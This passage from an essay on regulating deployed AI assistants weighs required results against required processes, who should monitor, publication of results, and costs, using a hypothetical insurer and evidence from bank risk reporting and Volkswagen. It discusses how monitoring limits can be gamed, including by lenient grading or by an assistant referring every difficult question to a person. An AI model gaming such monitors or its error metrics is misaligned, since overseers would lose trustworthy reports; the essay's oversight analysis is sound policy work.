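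Separate limits for different uses are better for the system's own performance. Basel's limit works because every bank forecasts the same quantity, whereas a wrong answer about a film and a wrong drug dose have little in common. Common rules suit the monitor's performance better. A standard could require every deployer of a high-risk system to detect a doubling of its declared error rate within a week, with no more than one false alarm a year, and let sector regulators decide what error rate is tolerable. Very rare failures would need an exception, because detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 29,000 checks. Deliberate tests are more practical for these failures.

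### Required results or required processes

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour "management-based" regulation, which requires companies to identify and manage the risks of their own systems. They describe AI as too varied and changeable for rigid barriers, but still think it should be regulated. A required process can also cover failures that have no metric yet. If the insurer gives its assistant a new tool, a duty to assess the change applies at once, but a limit on wrong answers may not cover the new risk.

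Supporters of required results can reply that wrong answers, not poor paperwork, harm customers. A company can hold every meeting, complete every form and still sell an inaccurate system. A required result also leaves engineers free to find the cheapest way to achieve it.

Vehicle emissions cases are a warning about fixed tests. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, the US Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of heavy-duty diesel engines in 1998 for failing to reduce emissions as the law required. They agreed to pay $83 million, the agency's largest enforcement settlement at the time. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* calls the later Volkswagen scandal another case of "teaching to the test". It describes flexibility as both the main advantage and the main challenge of rules based on results.

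A carmaker knows in advance what the official test involves. The insurer can't prepare the assistant for the daily sample in the same way, because any of the 20,000 answers might be in it. This makes required results more credible for live monitoring than for a fixed test. A standard still needs to require a process for responding to alarms, because no metric can fully specify the response. It should probably require both results from the monitor, including on planted faults, and a documented process for acting on what it finds.

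### Who should do the monitoring

The provider can see the same fault across many deployers and can repair it. It may also have access to the model's internal signals, which the insurer lacks. The deployer knows the correct answers, holds the logs and deals with the customers who suffer from mistakes. But both benefit from reporting a low error rate.

Evidence from banks suggests that this conflict of interest matters. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly observations of large US, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. If a bank forecasts honestly, its expected number of exceptions should be the same however risky or short of capital it is. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, while the quarterly average was 0.54. The researchers conclude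 that banks understated their risks when capital was scarce. They consider failing models a less likely explanation, partly because the comparison controlled for differences between banks and for market-wide shocks.

An independent body has less reason to be lenient, but it knows less about the system and may check it only occasionally. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that third-party evaluations are often one-off. An independent body that graded every sampled answer would also need access to a great deal of customer data.

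The insurer should therefore do the daily checks and send the results to its provider, while an independent body tests whether the insurer reports them honestly. Suppose that 8% of answers are wrong but the insurer reports 4%. If an auditor regraded 300 answers that the insurer had graded as correct, about 12 would turn out to be wrong. The auditor should choose the answers after the insurer has submitted its grades, and should also choose the planted faults.

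### Public or confidential results

Publishing monitoring methods and results lets customers compare systems and researchers find mistakes in a company's method. It also exposes the choices behind a good result, such as a narrow definition of error. Rao and colleagues report a workshop participant's concern that some companies have reasons to withhold information that is useful to society but unfavourable to them. A regulator that receives results in confidence may lack the staff to question them all.

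One argument for keeping monitoring results confidential is that it encourages companies to look for errors honestly. If every published error brings bad press or a lawsuit, a company has a reason not to look, and the company with the best monitor may appear to have the worst system. Publishing details of a successful attack can also help other attackers. Logs contain customers' private information, and some records reveal trade secrets.

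These arguments justify withholding particular records, but not the overall results. The insurer could publish its definitions, sample sizes, thresholds, error rates with uncertainty intervals, and the share of planted faults that its monitor found. It could give the regulator the individual conversations and attack texts, and publish a description of each weakness after repairing it. Publishing the monitor's detection rate beside the system's error rate would also show readers whether a company reported few errors because its system made few or because its monitor missed them.

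### Gaming, alert fatigue and small deployers

Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The threshold in the trading rule may have had this effect. Begley and colleagues found that banks just above the limit of four exceptions had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. The banks above the limit had already incurred many of the costs of leaving the green zone, so they had less to lose from further exceptions. At the insurer, staff could meet a limit on wrong answers by grading leniently or by having the assistant refer every difficult question to a person.

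The answer to this objection is to keep measuring and make gaming visible. Researchers could detect the banks' behaviour because the rule had produced forecasts, outcomes and a count of exceptions. The insurer should publish its referral rate alongside its error rate, and the auditor's second grading would expose lenient reviewers. Consequences that grow gradually also give a company less reason to manipulate results near a limit.

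Alert fatigue is a more practical objection. People who read mostly false alerts may start to dismiss them all, so adding monitors can make a system less safe. Abbas and colleagues cite evidence of a different lapse, in which both expert and novice reviewers rely too much on automated suggestions. A standard should therefore limit the number of alerts per reviewer as well as the false alarm rate of each monitor. A reviewer can tolerate ten monitors that each raise one false alarm a year, but not ten that each raise one a day. Planted faults help too, because they show when reviewers have stopped paying attention and give them real errors to find.

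Cost is the hardest objection to answer. The number of checks needed to detect a change depends on the size of the change and hardly at all on traffic. A small insurance broker whose assistant answers 200 questions a day would need the same 690 checks as the insurer to detect a rise from 4% to 8%. To match the insurer's detection time of 3.4 days, the broker would have to check every answer. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost.

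A standard can reduce this burden by limiting the harm done before detection instead of the number of days detection takes. If the broker checked 20 answers a day, it would take about five weeks to detect the rise, but its assistant would give only about 280 extra wrong answers in that time, compared with 2,700 at the insurer. Small deployers of the same assistant can also pool their results through the provider. Ten brokers each checking 20 answers a day could together detect a fault in the shared model as quickly as the insurer. Each would still have to check its own policy documents, because a mistake in one broker's documents would barely change the pooled error rate.
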